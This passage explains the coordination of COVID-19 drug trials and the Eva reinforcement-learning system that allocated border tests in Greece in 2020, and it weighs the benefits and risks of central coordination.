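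RECOVERY also found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths, but not among patients who needed no help with breathing. A trial of 118 people could hardly have detected that difference. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports that steroid use among hospital patients on oxygen rose from between 25 and 30 percent early in the pandemic to about 70 percent by May 2021. It cites an estimate that dexamethasone saved 650,000 lives worldwide in the second half of 2020, with a range of 130,000 to 1.4 million depending on how many patients received the drug and how well it worked.

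The RECOVERY trial enrolled about 15 percent of Britain's hospitalised COVID-19 patients. An analysis cited by Glasziou and colleagues estimates that if it had enrolled 50 percent, the first results would have come in mid-April instead of mid-June, saving another 2,880 lives in Britain. The trial would have needed the same total number of patients, but more of them would have enrolled early, and fewer patients would have been treated outside the trial while doctors waited for the results.

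A common protocol does not guarantee recruitment, however. DisCoVeRy, another large adaptive trial, aimed to recruit 3,200 patients in several European countries. Janiaud and colleagues report that by June 17, 2020, it had recruited 758 in France and one in the rest of Europe. The platform design alone does not explain RECOVERY's success, because that trial also had strong backing from health authorities and a simple procedure that busy hospitals could follow.

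### How Greece shared out its tests

In summer 2020, Greece used a learning system called Eva to coordinate exploration across the whole country. Eva decided which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19 at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe its use from August 6 to November 1 in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. In the peak season, about 42,000 households filled in arrival forms each day, but Greece could test only about 17 percent of those arriving. Around 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected.

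Eva worked in a loop:

1. Each household gave its origin, ages, genders and port of entry at least 24 hours before arrival.
2. Eva grouped the travellers into types. A type was usually a country, but Eva separated out a region if its results differed clearly from the rest of the country.
3. Each day, it estimated the share of infected people in each type from about two weeks of test results.
4. It gave each type a score that combined this estimate with the value of learning more about the type, and assigned a test to the type with the highest score.
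5. It adjusted that type's score to allow for the pending result and assigned the next test, continuing until it ran out of tests or travellers.
6. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them in its next estimates.

The estimates in step 3 use partial pooling, like those in the walking app. Each estimate is a weighted average of the type's own infection rate and the average rate of all types. The type's own rate has a weight equal to the number of its recent tests, and the average of all types has a weight of S, which Eva calculated from the data. Suppose S is 300 and the average is 2 infections per 1,000. If one of 50 travellers from a small country tests positive, the raw rate is 20 per 1,000, but the estimate is only 4.6. If 60 of 3,000 travellers from a large country test positive, the raw rate is the same, but the estimate is 18.4.

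The small country's estimate is still very uncertain, so it is worth testing more of its travellers. Without step 5, Eva would keep assigning tests to them until the first results arrived up to two days later, and by then it might have assigned thousands too many. Eva therefore updated its uncertainty as if each pending test had already given the expected result. In this example, assigning another 1,050 tests leaves the estimate at 4.6 per 1,000 but halves its standard deviation, from 3.6 to 1.8. This lowers the small country's score, so the next tests can go elsewhere.

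*Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, compares one day's calculated tests with and without this step. One type had an estimated 2.89 infections per 1,000 and another had 0.54. Without the step, the algorithm would have tested about 30 percent of the riskier type and more than half of the safer one. With it, the algorithm tested nearly all of the riskier type and very few of the safer one.

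Eva still tested a few travellers of every type, because infection rates could rise quickly in a country that had seemed safe. Unlike the batched methods, it could never stop exploring. Some officials at first considered these tests wasteful. The designers showed them charts of the uncertainty around each estimate, which made clear that a moderate estimate could hide a serious outbreak.

### How many more infections did Eva find?

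Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers in the peak season as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. They also compared it with policies that tested travellers according to their country's published COVID-19 figures:

| Alternative policy | Eva's advantage, August and September | Eva's advantage, October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 times | 1.36 times |
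| Cases per person | 1.45 times | 1.09 times |
| Deaths per person | 1.37 times | 1.13 times |
| Share of tests positive | 1.25 times | 1.14 times |

The advantage shrank in October because fewer travellers came and Greece could test a larger share of them, so it mattered less which travellers it chose to test.

These figures are counterfactual estimates, because Greece never ran the alternatives alongside Eva. Bastani and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting, which weights each infection Eva found by how likely the other policy would have been to find it, relative to Eva. Suppose Eva tested 80 percent of one type of traveler and found 40 infections, and tested 5 percent of another type and found 2. A random policy that tested 20 percent of both would have been a quarter as likely to find each of the first 40 and four times as likely to find each of the other 2. It would have found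 about 10 + 8 = 18 infections, compared with Eva's 42.

The method works only if Eva tested some travellers of every type that the alternative would have tested, so exploration also made the evaluation possible. The estimates are still uncertain because a few infections in rarely tested types can affect them greatly. Random testing would have found an estimated 54 percent as many infections as Eva did, give or take 9 percentage points.

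Published figures were a poor guide to the travellers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta suggest that people who holidayed in Greece that summer were probably younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks than the people tested in their home countries. Eva collected data on the travellers themselves.

The results are good evidence that learning from recent tests helps, but weaker evidence that central control does, because all the alternatives in the table were national policies too. Nobody compared Eva with 40 ports that each learned separately. Separate ports would probably have done badly with rare types. If 400 travellers from one country are tested over two weeks, split evenly among 40 ports, each port gets ten results. Even if 2 percent of the travellers are infected, a port has an 82 percent chance of finding no infections, while a shared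 database would probably contain about eight.

Sharing results would not have been enough either, because forty ports with the same data would all have identified the same country as uncertain in the morning and assigned their exploratory tests to it. To avoid that, each port would also have needed to see the others' pending tests and take them into account.

Trial registries gave COVID-19 investigators a list of each other's trials. *Open science saves lives* (Besançon, Peiffer-Smadja and colleagues, 2021) reports that there was still a great deal of duplication despite registration. Investigators could see the other hydroxychloroquine trials but did not have to change their own plans because of them.

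### The case against a coordinator

Some repetition is valuable. Besançon and colleagues distinguish replication, which deliberately checks a finding, from duplication, which repeats work by accident. If a coordinator removed every similar trial, it would also remove the replications that could reveal its own mistakes.

RECOVERY shows why such checks matter. *Repurposing Chloroquine Against Multiple Diseases With Special Attention to SARS-CoV-2* notes that critics questioned its high dose of hydroxychloroquine, 2,400 milligrams in the first 24 hours. A separate trial at a lower dose could address that criticism in a way that a larger trial at the same dose could not. RECOVERY also studied only hospital patients, so its result did not show whether the drug helped people with milder illness or prevented infection.

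Replication does not require a hundred small trials, though. If the 75,217 people planned for the smaller hydroxychloroquine trials had all been hospital patients, they could have filled about 34 trials of 2,200 people each. A coordinator could have used a few trials to check the main result, others to test different doses and patients, and the rest to test other drugs.

Another objection is that a coordinator may lack local knowledge. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and staff, and a protocol that works in one may be impractical in another. In Greece, officials could use knowledge that the Eva algorithm did not have. Eva chose whom to test, but officials set each port's testing budget. They also decided which countries' travellers had to show a negative test before arrival, using Eva's estimates alongside other considerations.

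The most serious risk is that one mistake affects every decision. Bastani and colleagues tested a standard machine-learning method they could have used for Eva's estimates. When they added a single invented positive result from one country to more than 67,000 real results, the estimated infection rate fell by 81 percent in a second country and rose sixfold in a third. With this method, one stray result could have changed testing at every Greek border the next morning. Eva's simpler formula was much more stable. Its designers also wanted tests of each type of traveler spread over several ports and laboratories, so that Eva would still have data on that type if one site broke down.

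Separate decision-makers can also make the same mistake if they all rely on the same faulty evidence. In spring 2020, a study in *The Lancet* linked hydroxychloroquine to harm, and many separately managed trials of the drug paused recruitment. The study was later retracted because Surgisphere, the company that supplied its data, would not share them for checking.

Regulators can also stop several trials at once. According to *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, regulators closed the trial's hydroxychloroquine group early for reasons outside the trial. PRINCIPLE was testing the drug in people who were ill at home, whom RECOVERY did not cover. Because of the closure, PRINCIPLE had too few patients to show whether the drug kept people out of hospital.

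A coordinator might not have avoided the rush to hydroxychloroquine either. The organisers of the largest trials chose it too, and a single authority acting on the same early evidence could have sent even more patients to it. A safer arrangement would set aside some patients for less popular treatments and let a few independent teams test the leading ones. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend that research teams agree in advance to measure the same outcomes and pool their patients' data. Investigators could then combine small trials into a reliable answer while each team kept control of its own trial. The teams could still all choose the same drug, however.
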